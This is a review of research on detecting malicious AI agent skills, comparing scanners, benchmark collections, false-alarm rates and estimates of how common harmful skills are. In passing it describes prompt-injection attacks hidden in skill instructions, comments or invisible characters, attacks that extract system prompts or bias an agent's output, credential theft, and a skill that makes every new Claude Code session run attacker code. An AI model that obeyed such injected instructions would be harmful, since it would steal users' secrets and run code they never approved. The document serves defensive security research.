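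A dynamic test could flag research-lookup even when it works correctly. Without a key, the skill can't query OpenRouter, and the log would show little. With a decoy key, it would send the decoy to an outside server, which is the first sign of theft that *Do Not Mention This to the User* lists. Comparing this with a run without the skill wouldn't clear it, because the skill does cause the traffic. A better test would plant several decoys, including SSH keys. Research-lookup should send only the OpenRouter key, and only to OpenRouter, whereas a malicious skill would probably take the SSH keys too or use another address.

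Requiring strong evidence before calling a skill malicious reduces false positives. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) sends a skill to the sandbox only if an LLM judge and a marketplace scanner such as VirusTotal both flag it, and calls it malicious only if the sandbox log records a specific harmful act that the skill caused. This rule misses skills whose payloads stay dormant in the sandbox.

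### Combining the evidence

Each method misses things that another can find, so several teams combine them. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer scanner and measured what each layer adds.

The first layer applies 58,674 pattern rules, most written for ordinary malware. The team kept each match with a severity level and did not combine the matches into a score.

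In the second layer, Claude Opus 4.8 uses the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes and is told to treat the skill's instructions as untrusted. The model carries out safe steps with dummy data. When it reaches a dangerous step, such as sending credentials or running an unknown program from the internet, it skips the step and records the command and the reason as evidence.

If the record includes a remark that the model refused to upload a password, the refusal could reflect an instruction in the skill or only the model's own caution. The scanner therefore tries to trace each remark to a line in the skill's files and gives little weight to those it can't trace.

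It then groups related observations into patterns, such as a download followed by the launch of the downloaded file. Each pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The scanner multiplies these points by a factor for the quality of the evidence. Five of its seven grades are:

| Evidence | Multiplier | Limit on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A remark with no source in the skill's files | 0.45 | At most 25 |
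| An instruction in the files that the model didn't carry out | 0.70 | None |
| A clearly dangerous command in the files that the model blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| Behaviour that the sandbox recorded | 1.00 | None |
| Recorded behaviour with several independent traces | 1.15 | None |

The dynamic score for the whole skill is

min(100, strongest pattern + 0.1 × sum of the other patterns + bonus)

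where the bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15, depending on how many independent groups of evidence there are. Suppose a skill's files contain a high-severity instruction that the model didn't carry out, which scores 100 × 0.70 = 70. The sandbox also recorded two low-severity behaviours, at 40 each, and the bonus is 5. The score is 70 + 0.1 × (40 + 40) + 5 = 83. A plain sum would have passed 150, and an average of the three patterns would have been 50. The formula lets one serious finding dominate, and keeps a pile of minor ones from looking like a serious one.

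The scanner treats a score of 35 as the threshold for malicious behaviour. A single low-severity behaviour in the sandbox record would score 40, unless one of the scanner's caps on weak evidence applied. The scores are not probabilities, and the team hasn't tested how other weights, multipliers or caps would change the results.

In the third layer, a large language model, Qwen3.5 122B, plans an investigation and gives tasks to smaller models, which examine the evidence and search a collection of threat reports. The large model, not the formula, then decides the verdict based on their findings and gives its own risk score. A very high dynamic score can end the investigation early. If three rounds produce no answer, the case goes to a person, although this never happened in the test.

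### What each layer added

Truong-Le and colleagues collected 400 harmful and 300 harmless skills, developed the scanner on 560 of them and held back 80 harmful and 60 harmless ones for the final test. They gave the third layer different evidence each time, and also ran Cisco's scanner on the same 140 skills:

| Scanner | Harmful skills caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
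| Third layer, skill's own content only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and static evidence | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and dynamic evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Content and both | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Cisco, default settings | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco with its LLM judge | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |

Dynamic evidence made the biggest difference, catching more harmful skills and cutting false alarms by three quarters. Part of the improvement probably comes from the sandbox agent, a capable model that reads the instructions and explains what it refused to do. The comparison can't separate the benefit of running the skill from that of having a second, stronger model read it.

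Static evidence alone cut the number of harmful skills caught from 54 to 28. Truong-Le and colleagues don't explain this. The reasoning model may have taken a lack of serious matches as reassurance, although the rules were never designed to detect harmful prose. The number of matches was a poor guide to risk, since the YARA rules gave an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per harmful one. When the model also had dynamic evidence, adding the static matches helped it catch five more harmful skills without missing any it had caught before. If the matches made no real difference, five changes would all go in the same direction about one time in 16, so this gain is suggestive at best.

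Cisco's default scanner caught more harmful skills than the full system, but it also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. Its LLM judge added to these false alarms. The judge ran on Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model than those in the full system, so the comparison is uneven. But a better model might not solve the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner flagged between 39% and 59% of the harmless skills when run with each of five larger models.

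The samples are small. Five false alarms among 60 skills are consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 4% to 18%, and 68 catches out of 80 fit a recall of about 76% to 91%. At the observed rates, if 2% of skills were risky, only 17% of the scanner's alarms would be correct. Each skill also went through the sandbox and the reasoning stage just once, and either could give a different result on another run.

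Near-copies may have made the test easier. Truong-Le and colleagues kept identical skills on the same side of the split between development and test, but did nothing about near-copies. One of the harmful test skills is a wallet-tracker, and the ClawHavoc attackers reused that name many times. If near-copies of this skill were in the development set, the team may have tuned the scanner on them. Running a clone detector over the collection before splitting it would have removed this doubt.

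Research-lookup was one of the five false alarms. Its dynamic score was 27.5, below the threshold, which is what two weak patterns capped at 25 each would give (25 + 2.5). One finding in the scanner's report classifies the Parallel installer as harmless setup (confidence 100), but another classifies the same command as remote code execution (confidence 92). A third classifies the OpenRouter key as stolen data, and a fourth lists the theft as unconfirmed. The final verdict was malware, with a risk score of 92.

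The scanner was right about a skill called evm-blockchain-monitor. Its instructions, like those of research-lookup, download and run an installer and send data to an outside server. But its installer comes from the file storage of the chat service Discord, and its data goes to a bare IP address under the label "telemetry". In research-lookup, the installer comes from the company whose search service the skill uses, and the key goes to the company that issued it. The skills' files contained all the facts needed to tell the two apart, but the reasoning model still misjudged one of them.

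## How well do scanners do on skills whose status is known?

To measure a scanner's recall and false-positive rate, researchers need skills already labelled as harmful or harmless. Real malware is hard to collect because marketplaces often delete harmful skills soon after they are reported, so researchers also write their own. Two similarly named collections allow the widest comparisons. The first, MalSkillBench, dates from June 2026. In August, *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled MalSkillBench's harmful skills with those from ten other sources to make the second, MaliciousSkillBench.

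### How MalSkillBench came together

MalSkillBench contains 3,944 harmful skills. Guo and colleagues collected 703 of them from ClawHub, took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and generated the other 3,214 with a language model.

The generated skills follow a grid designed to include attacks that are rare in practice. Each cell combines a kind of attack, a harmful behaviour and a place to hide the payload. The three kinds of attack are code injection, prompt injection and a mixed kind, in which the instructions prepare something that a script then uses. Nine behaviours, such as stealing passwords, work with all three kinds. Six others, such as making the agent reveal its system prompt, act on the agent itself and need prompt injection. Code injection has four hiding places and the other kinds have three each, so the grid has 9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 108 cells.

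To fill a cell, the generator wrote a new skill, using a popular harmless skill as a disguise and two examples from known malicious Python packages or collections of prompt injections. An agent then used the new skill for its advertised purpose in a monitored sandbox. The skill entered the collection if the sandbox record contained a sign of the intended harm, such as a connection to the planned address, or if a second language model reported at least 70% confidence that the harm had occurred. Otherwise the generator got feedback and up to three more tries.

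Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for code injection, 91.9% for mixed attacks and 75.8% for prompt injection. The agent often didn't act on prompt injections hidden in comments or invisible characters, and these had the lowest pass rate, at 62.5%. Two security researchers checked 300 of the accepted skills and agreed with every label.

The 4,000 harmless skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub. Guo and colleagues chose them because a false alarm on a popular skill affects many users, and because attackers often imitate popular skills.

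### Recall against false alarms

Guo and colleagues ran nine scanners made for skills, some of them in two modes. These are eight of the 12 set-ups:

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False alarms (of 4,000) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 | 80.5% | 88.6% |
| Cisco, with LLM judge | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 71.4% | 80.7% |
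| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent's A.I.G) | Language model | 86.6% | 620 | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 | 56.6% | 67.6% |
| Cisco, static | Rules | 35.6% | 384 | 78.5% | 49.0% |
| Sentry, static | Rules | 28.7% | 548 | 67.3% | 40.2% |
| Snyk | Rules | 28.7% | 82 | 93.2% | 43.8% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 99.5% | 35.5% |

The scanners with a language model catch far more harmful skills than those without one, but the best of them still flags 23% of the harmless skills. One reason is that many harmless skills, like research-lookup, need the same powers as harmful ones. Using Sentry's scanner instead of Tencent's would catch 463 more harmful skills and add 317 false alarms.

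F1 is a poor way to rank these tools because about half of the collection is harmful. A program that flagged every skill would have 100% recall, 49.6% precision and an F1 of 66.4%, which is higher than the F1 of the last four tools in the table and almost as high as SkillScan-Security's.

Sentry's scanner also used a different language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, while Cisco's and Tencent's used GPT-5.4-mini. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the F1 of Tencent's scanner varied by more than 20 points depending on the model, so some of Sentry's lead could come from its model.

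### Attacks written in prose

Most scanners did worse when the payload was in the instructions:

| Scanner | Code injection | Mixed | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Cisco, with LLM judge | 96.5% | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 99.1% | 74.8% |
| Cisco, static | 46.9% | 72.0% | 18.7% |

Guo and colleagues report in their abstract that the strongest detector has 98.4% recall on code injection and that detection collapses on prompt injection. Their results contradict this. The 98.4% is the recall of Sentry's scanner on the whole collection, and that scanner caught nearly all the prompt injections. The other scanners were weak on prompt injection.

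Detection was worst for skills that slip biased or false statements into the agent's output, where AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% and Cisco's LLM judge 32.1%. Harmless skills also tell the agent what to write, so a judge has to decide whether such an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. For example, a skill for company reports might require a cheerful tone and a link to the company's site.

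Rule-based detection depends on visible traces of an attack. Without its judge, Cisco's scanner caught 77.3% of the mixed attacks in which the instructions download a file for a script to run, but fewer than 21% of the prompt injections in each hiding place.

### Tools made for packages and chatbots

Guo and colleagues tested five scanners for malicious software packages and six filters that detect prompt injection in text sent to a chatbot, tools that some security teams already have. None was usable on its own. Among the package scanners, Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% of the harmful skills but flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless ones, while Datadog's GuardDog raised only 49 false alarms but caught 15.4% of the harmful skills. Among the filters, Attention Tracker flagged every skill in the collection, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 raised 6 false alarms and caught 12.9% of the harmful skills.

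Guo and colleagues tested every pairing of a package scanner, which looks for dangerous code, with a filter that looks for text trying to override instructions. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, several pairs caught all the harmful skills but also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. When both tools had to agree, some pairs raised no false alarms but caught at most 5% of the harmful skills. Adding such tools to Sentry's or Tencent's scanner raised F1 by less than half a point at best.

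Checking each alarm works better. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, describe a scanner that sends every suspected problem to a second language model with three questions:

- Is the reported behaviour a working part of the skill, or only a quoted example or a test file?
- Could content that the user doesn't control, such as a web page, determine what the agent does?
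- Would the result go beyond what the user has authorised?

The model must support each answer with a quotation, and the scanner discards quotations that don't match the skill's files. In a test of the scanner's parts, this check cut the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6% and left recall at 96.0%.

On 1,000 skills from MalSkillBench, half of them harmful, the scanner had 91.0% recall and a 1.2% false-positive rate. Its F1 of 0.947 was higher than that of the four scanners it was compared with, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's. These results are much better than any in Guo and colleagues' test. But on SkillTrustBench, another collection, the scanner flagged 7.1% of the harmless skills, so the false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless skills a test includes.

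### Real malware from a few accounts

The 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub are much less varied than the generated ones. Of these, 607 (86.3%) require the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first, as in ClawHavoc, and 609 (86.6%) mainly serve to deliver malware. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 (81%), and 247 target cryptocurrency wallets or related secrets.

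Part of this concentration comes from how the team searched. They started with skills named in published security reports, then looked for others by the same accounts. This method would collect hundreds of samples from an attacker who published hundreds of skills, but would miss an attacker who published a single skill and avoided notice. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't start from known accounts when they scanned ClawHub, and they also traced most of the malware they confirmed to two accounts.

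Only 12 of the 703 skills attack the agent itself. Another unusual skill, project-init, adds a command to Claude Code's settings so that every new session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never uses the skill again.

Several scanners score very differently on these real samples than on the whole collection:

| Scanner | Recall, all 3,944 harmful skills | Recall, 703 real samples |
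|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with LLM judge | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |

VirusTotal's rise comes almost entirely from skills that deliver malware. It caught 99.3% of those 609 skills, but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials and 3 of the 18 that steal other data. Snyk's scanner checks the declared prerequisites that malware-delivery attacks abuse. AI-Infra-Guard did worse because many of the samples are short and give a language model little to interpret.

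Guo and colleagues name Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal as the leaders on real samples, but by their own figures for separate behaviours, Sentry's full scanner caught at least 648 of the 703 (92%). VirusTotal therefore came third at best, having overtaken Tencent's scanner but not the two strongest set-ups with language models.

VirusTotal probably also benefited from hindsight. When it first reported on the "Yahoo Finance" skill, which was of this kind, no antivirus engine flagged it. Guo and colleagues ran their test after security companies had published such findings, so the engines had had time to add signatures. The 87.9% therefore better reflects how VirusTotal handles known campaigns than how it would handle new ones. Several studies cited by Wang and colleagues also show that attackers can disguise harmful skills to evade scanners, so recall on known samples probably overstates how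 well scanners would do against a careful attacker.

### Choices that favour some scanners

ClawHub had already screened all 4,000 harmless skills, and VirusTotal is part of that screening. A skill that VirusTotal had flagged as malicious was unlikely to be among the site's most downloaded. VirusTotal's four false alarms are therefore weak evidence of how often it would flag a harmless skill that nobody had screened. Guo and colleagues relied on the screening and the download counts as evidence that the skills were harmless, and don't report reading the skills. If a harmful skill had passed the screening, a scanner that flagged it would have been marked wrong.

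Guo and colleagues checked the generated prompt injections less strictly than they checked code. They accepted a skill whether the agent obeyed the injected instruction or noticed and refused it. Some of the 1,300 injections therefore did no harm in the sandbox, though the researchers don't say how many.

Labeling a refused injection harmful is reasonable, since another agent might follow it. But this rule probably inflates the scores of scanners that use a language model. An injection that one model detected and refused is likely easier for another model to detect, and injections with no visible effect on the agent were left out.

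Some generated skills also contain text left over from the process of making them. Wang and colleagues searched their pooled collection for seven kinds of leftover text and found at least one kind in 904 skills from MalSkillBench. The most common kind, found in 888 skills across the whole collection, was a line marking where the original SKILL.md began or ended. A real attacker would have no reason to leave such a line in, and it could alert a judge that somebody had altered the skill, though Guo and colleagues' results don't show whether it did.

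### Pooling the collections

Published collections of harmful skills contain duplicates, so adding up their sizes overstates how many distinct skills researchers have. Wang and colleagues started with 8,414 harmful records from 11 sources. Removing identical files and those that differed only in formatting left 7,539 distinct skills. MalSkillBench alone fell from 3,944 to 3,430. The comparison apparently covered only SKILL.md, so two skills with the same instructions but different scripts would count as one.

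Smaller collections have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues combined 257 harmful records from two earlier sources and had 117 skills left after removing duplicates and samples they couldn't obtain. One of those sources has 157 skills. Guo and colleagues point out that 86 of them come from a single upload that imitates brands such as Spotify and LinkedIn, all built on nearly the same template.

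Wang and colleagues also grouped the distinct skills into families by structural similarity. Their program first replaced names, web addresses, file paths and similar details with placeholders, so that two versions of one template would match. It then combined five similarity measures into one score, giving the most weight to shared three-word sequences and TF-IDF, and linked any two skills that scored at least 0.68. As in Zhu and colleagues' clone graph, skills connected by a chain of links formed one family.

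The program grouped the skills into 4,588 families, of which 3,219 had a single member. The largest had 146 members from three collections. Chains of links can merge unlike skills, but the program flagged only 15 families for this. A language model read 72 pairs of skills, each pair from the same family, and judged that every pair shared a template. This supports the program's links but doesn't show how many related skills it missed.

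Pooling also exposed 34 skills labeled harmful in one record and harmless in another. In one case, all four records came from the test collection AgentTrap and contained the same SKILL.md for working with spreadsheets. Two were harmful test cases and two were harmless, probably because the surrounding test set-ups differed. Wang and colleagues excluded all 34. Their final collection has 7,505 harmful skills and 2,235 harmless ones.

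### Copies matter less than sources

A classifier trained on one version of a harmful skill and tested on another can score well by memorizing the template they share. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by training the same classifier on different splits of the collection. The classifier gives each word and pair of words a TF-IDF weight, then uses a support vector machine to find the boundary that best separates harmful skills from harmless ones.

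| What the test set contains | Macro-F1 | Harmful skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the skills | 0.932 | 1,448 of 1,501 (96.5%) | 42 of 447 (9.4%) |
| Only harmful families absent from training | 0.916 | 1,420 of 1,501 (94.6%) | 39 of 447 (8.7%) |
| Only sources absent from training | 0.665 | 802 of 839 (95.6%) | 340 of 545 (62.4%) |

Keeping families apart lowered the score by 0.016. The scores of two other word- or character-based classifiers fell by 0.022 and 0.038. Near-copies therefore inflate the results a little. The experiment can't show the effect of identical copies, because the team removed them before every test. The team also didn't group the harmless skills into families.

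Holding out whole sources from training had a much larger effect, nearly all of it from false alarms. The classifier still caught about 95% of the harmful skills, but it flagged most unfamiliar harmless skills as harmful.

A likely reason is that the training data had too few kinds of harmless skill. With three sources held out, 1,643 of the 1,690 harmless skills left for training and tuning came from SkillTrustBench. The classifier could learn that collection's vocabulary and layout as signs of safety, and then flag harmless skills written differently. For example, it correctly passed a skill for the website builder Wix when the training data included other skills from the same source, but flagged the same file when they were missing.

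The size of the drop is specific to this test, whose three held-out sources have very different mixes of harmful and harmless skills. One has 728 harmful skills and no harmless ones, another has 455 harmless and 21 harmful, and the third has 90 of each. The second source produced 293 of the 340 false alarms. When Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless skills, the false-positive rate on unseen sources fell to 43.3%, still more than seven times the 5.6% rate on a random split with equal numbers. Deleting the leftover construction text made almost no difference.

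Scanners with fixed rules don't learn from a training set, so this problem affects them less directly. But their developers choose rules and cutoffs by testing on a collection of skills, and a cutoff that works on one source may work badly on another. Truong-Le and colleagues, for example, took two thirds of their harmless skills from a list that supplied no harmful ones.

### One scanner, recall from 2.5% to 92.7%

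Published recall figures for Cisco's scanner range from 2.5% to 92.7%. One of the low figures comes from Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, who tested it on marketplace skills that their own detection methods had flagged and people had then reviewed. The figures make more sense next to the settings and the share of harmless skills flagged:

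| Recall | Harmless skills flagged | Setting | Skills tested | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.1% | No language model, SKILL.md only, serious findings only | Three held-out sources | Wang and colleagues |
| 6.4% | 0.8% | Same | Whole collection | Wang and colleagues |
| 12.7% | 2.5% | Same, but medium findings also count | Whole collection | Wang and colleagues |
| 15.4% | 0 of 13 | Apparently no language model | 78 reviewed marketplace skills | Etteib and colleagues |
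| 35.6% | 9.6% | No language model | MalSkillBench | Guo and colleagues |
| 85% | 67% | Small language model, scanner's own verdict | 140 skills | Truong-Le and colleagues |
| 91% | 55% | No language model, any alert counts | 140 skills | Truong-Le and colleagues |
| 92.7% | 36.6% | Language model | MalSkillBench | Guo and colleagues |

The effect of the language model is clearest, because Guo and colleagues tested the same skills with and without it. Turning it on raised recall from 35.6% to 92.7% and nearly quadrupled the false alarms.

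Truong-Le and colleagues reached 91% recall without a language model by classifying a skill as harmful if it set off even one alert, however minor. They chose that threshold on their development set, but the typical harmless skill in their test also set off one alert. Recall fell to 85% when they added a language model, which looks odd beside Guo and colleagues' result. The drop is probably because they also switched from counting alerts to using the scanner's own verdict. The small size of their model may also have contributed.

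Although the 91% and the 92.7% are close, they describe very different performance. A scanner that flagged skills at random would have equal recall and false-positive rates, so the gap between the two rates shows how well a scanner separates harmful skills from harmless ones. The gap is 56 points in Guo and colleagues' test with the language model and 36 points in Truong-Le and colleagues' test without one.

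At the other end, Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only SKILL.md, so it couldn't detect a payload in a separate script. They counted only findings that Cisco's scanner rates high or critical. Also counting medium findings doubled recall to 12.7%.

The choice of skills can't explain the rest of the gap between 6.4% and 35.6%, because MalSkillBench supplies almost half of Wang and colleagues' harmful skills. In Guo and colleagues' test, the scanner without a language model caught about 1,400 of the 3,944 skills. Even if every duplicate that Wang and colleagues removed was among those 1,400, nearly 900 would remain, or more than 11% of the pooled collection. The scanner should therefore have caught at least 11% if it had run the same way, even if it caught nothing from the other sources. It probably fell short because of the missing scripts, the stricter cutoff and differences between scanner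 versions.

Recall was even lower on the held-out sources. The settings were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of skills. Most of the harmful skills in those sources came from SkillHarm, a collection researchers made by inserting harm into existing skills.

Etteib and colleagues' figure is based on 10 detections among 65 harmful skills, so the true rate for skills of this kind could be from about 9% to 26%. Their sample also contains only skills that one of their own methods had flagged. It is useful for finding attacks that Cisco's scanner misses, but it is a poor basis for comparing the two detectors because it excludes any harmful skill that their methods missed.

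NVIDIA's SkillSpector varies in the same way. It caught none of the 839 harmful skills from the held-out sources when Wang and colleagues ran it without a language model. Zhao and colleagues ran it with one, and it caught an average of 88.2% of the harmful skills in their test.

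## What happens when scanners are run over a whole marketplace?

Skills in a marketplace have no labels to check a scanner against, so a full scan produces only a list of flagged skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the results that three marketplaces published in March 2026. ClawHub had flagged 46.8% of its skills, skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%.

The paper treats these figures as shares of malicious skills, but the labels mean less than that. Nearly all of ClawHub's own flags are for "suspicious" skills, which a user should look into before trusting. The team also ran two scanners of its own choosing, Cisco's and a judge built on the language model GPT-5.3, over skills from both ClawHub and skills.sh:

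| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's reviewing program | 41.9% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 judge | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |

The last two rows compare the marketplaces using the same tools. The GPT-5.3 judge flagged 1.4 times as large a share of skills on ClawHub as on skills.sh, and Cisco's scanner flagged 1.2 times as large a share. The published rates differ by a factor of two, so part of that gap comes from differences in the scanners each marketplace uses, not in the skills.

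Counting by repository makes the figures look worse. On skills.sh, 19.3% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installs, the share was 61.4%. The more skills a repository has, the more likely it is that at least one will be flagged. If a scanner flags 5% of harmless skills and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one skill in 64% of repositories that hold 20 harmless skills. A company that blocked every repository with a flagged skill would block most of the popular ones.

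### How often scanners agree

Five scanners had examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. At least one of them flagged 8,402 skills, or 31%.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,032 |
| 2 | 1,629 |
| 3 | 540 |
| 4 | 168 |
| 5 | 33 |

Of the flagged skills, 72% were flagged by only one scanner. The GPT-5.3 judge flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, while Cisco's scanner flagged 10% of the skills that the judge flagged. These percentages differ because the judge raised about three times as many alarms.

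*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three scanners on 67,453 skills, using the latest versions on ClawHub on 31 May. The scanners are VirusTotal, a set of static pattern rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. The team works for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation. ClawHub's reviewing program, ClawScan, then gives each skill a final verdict. It called 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

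| Scanner | Skills flagged | Flagged by no other scanner | Flagged among the 206 "malicious" skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 26,527 | 14 |
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 1,821 | 150 |
| Static rules | 4,434 (6.6%) | 805 | 26 |

Koc and colleagues emphasise that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Most of these single-scanner alarms came from SkillSpector, which flagged almost half of the marketplace, far more than either of the other two. At least one other scanner also flagged 65% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged and 82% of those that the static rules flagged. The Jaccard similarity between VirusTotal's and SkillSpector's alarms is only 0.09, but it could not have exceeded 0.16 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did.

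VirusTotal and the static rules still agree only weakly. They flagged 586 skills in common, compared with about 340 expected if each had flagged as many skills as it did, but at random.

It is harder to explain why SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, when a scanner that flagged 48.7% of the marketplace at random would have flagged about 100. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners' different targets, since VirusTotal looks for malware in files and SkillSpector looks at instructions and declared capabilities. That could explain a result near 100, but not one so far below chance. Missing results may also be the reason. The team counts the 1,247 skills with no SkillSpector result as not flagged, and the other 192 malicious skills could all be among them. The paper doesn't report how many of the 206 had a result.

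VirusTotal's high score in the same column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ClawScan reads the scanners' output before it reaches a verdict, so a VirusTotal alarm can itself cause a matching verdict. A "malicious" verdict also doesn't always mean malware. ClawScan gave that verdict to a browser-automation skill because it openly promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, although the skill may do no harm to the person who installs it.

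Counting how many scanners flag a skill doesn't solve the problem. All three scanners flagged the same 468 skills, but SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the skills ClawScan judged malicious, so ClawScan must have given at least 454 of the 468 a less severe verdict. Scanners can agree because they react to the same harmless feature. For example, research-lookup reads a key and contacts an outside service, which is enough to trigger several kinds of rule.

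Flag rates also change over time. VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in March, but only 8.0% of those with a result at the end of May. ClawHub grew a great deal in between, but growth could explain the whole drop only if almost none of the added skills were flagged. VirusTotal or ClawHub probably changed what counts as a flag, though neither study reports such a change.

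### Checking a skill against its repository

A skill that sends files to an outside server looks alarming by itself but ordinary in the repository of a company that sells file storage. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether this kind of context could clear flagged skills.

The team began with 8,153 cases, each a skill in a particular repository, that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 judge had rated as serious. They picked 3,000 at random and downloaded the repositories for 2,887 of them. A language model then read part of each repository and rated how well the skill's subject, code and documentation fitted the project, and whether the project itself looked malicious. The team combined this rating (70%) with one for the repository's age, size, activity and popularity (30%).

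Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. The skill's subject closely matched the repository's in 45.9% of cases and moderately matched it in another 26.1%. This is good evidence that many serious alarms concern skills that do what their project needs.

The study is much weaker evidence that only 0.52% of the flagged skills are harmful, because its sample leaves out some skills. It contains none from ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place and the published flag rate was highest, because authors upload those skills directly and there is no GitHub repository to check. The team also left out skills in the top folder of a repository.

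The definition of "suspicious" is also narrow. It covers only the 15 cases where the skill fits the code around it, the repository as a whole looks suspicious, and the repository isn't a security tool. A harmful skill added to a legitimate project would not count, because the project would look fine. The definition also excludes another 121 cases (4.2%) where the repository was a poor match for the skill or too immature to judge the skill by.

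The model read at most 200 lines of the SKILL.md and README files and at most 100 lines from each of three other files, so it could miss a payload further down or in a file it didn't read. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and found all of them benign, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of harmful repositories as high as 15%.

An attacker can also supply the context by copying a credible project, as in the Paperclip and FakeGit campaigns. Having few stars doesn't set a new account apart, because most honest accounts have few too. Of the flagged skills' repositories, 43.4% had no stars, and these repositories resembled 1,500 others picked for comparison in age, size and popularity. Holzbauer and colleagues accept that a careful attacker could build a convincing repository, and present the score as a way to rank alarms for review.

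### How many skills are really harmful?

*Do Not Mention This to the User* gives the most careful estimate of the base rate of malicious skills. It confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills listed on two marketplaces, SkillsMP and skills.rest, in January 2026. That is 0.16%, or one in 627.

Pattern rules and a language model selected 4,287 skills to run in a sandbox, each for up to 60 seconds at a time. Two researchers then separately read the code and logs of the 762 that had shown a warning sign. They counted a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious, which excluded many legitimate tools for security testing and password management. The marketplaces later removed all 157 skills that met this standard.

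The figure is a minimum because each step can miss harmful skills. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The researchers read 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates to see what the sandbox had missed. Eight of them (about 1.9%) were attacks that needed more than one session to unfold. At that rate, all 4,130 would include about 80 more harmful skills, which would raise the base rate to 0.24%.

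Another 93.2% of the 413 contained triggers that never fired within the time limit. The paper doesn't report how many of these would have done harm. If all of them had, the base rate would be about 4%. That is unlikely, because the paper lists them separately from the missed attacks, but much of the uncertainty about the base rate comes from code that never ran.

Security companies give higher figures. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills. It also found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills, but that category includes careless mistakes. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports the largest count, from the antivirus company ESET, but doesn't explain how ESET decided which skills were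 malicious.

| Study | Skills examined | Judged harmful | Share | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% | Two people read flagged skills |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Sandbox, then two people |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | ClawScan's automated verdict |
| ESET, in Help Net Security | Nearly 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% | Not explained |
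| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% | Sandbox and review of the evidence |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 payloads | 1.9% | Confirmed by Snyk |

Much of the spread probably comes from a few prolific attackers. Without the two accounts behind most of Zhao and colleagues' 627 skills, the share they found would be 0.11%. Without the 85 skills in which one publisher imitated different brands, the share in *Do Not Mention This to the User* would be 0.07%. A marketplace's base rate can therefore rise severalfold within days if one person uploads a few hundred copies, and fall again when the marketplace removes them.

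The size of the collection also affects the share of skills found to be malicious. Between March and May, ESET's count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000, but the number of skills it scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from 1% to about 0.3%. A study that starts with marketplaces where people have already reported malware will find a higher rate than one that covers everything.

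VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 submitted skills. Submissions are not a random sample of any marketplace, so a collection like this is better for studying attackers' methods than for estimating how common malicious skills are.

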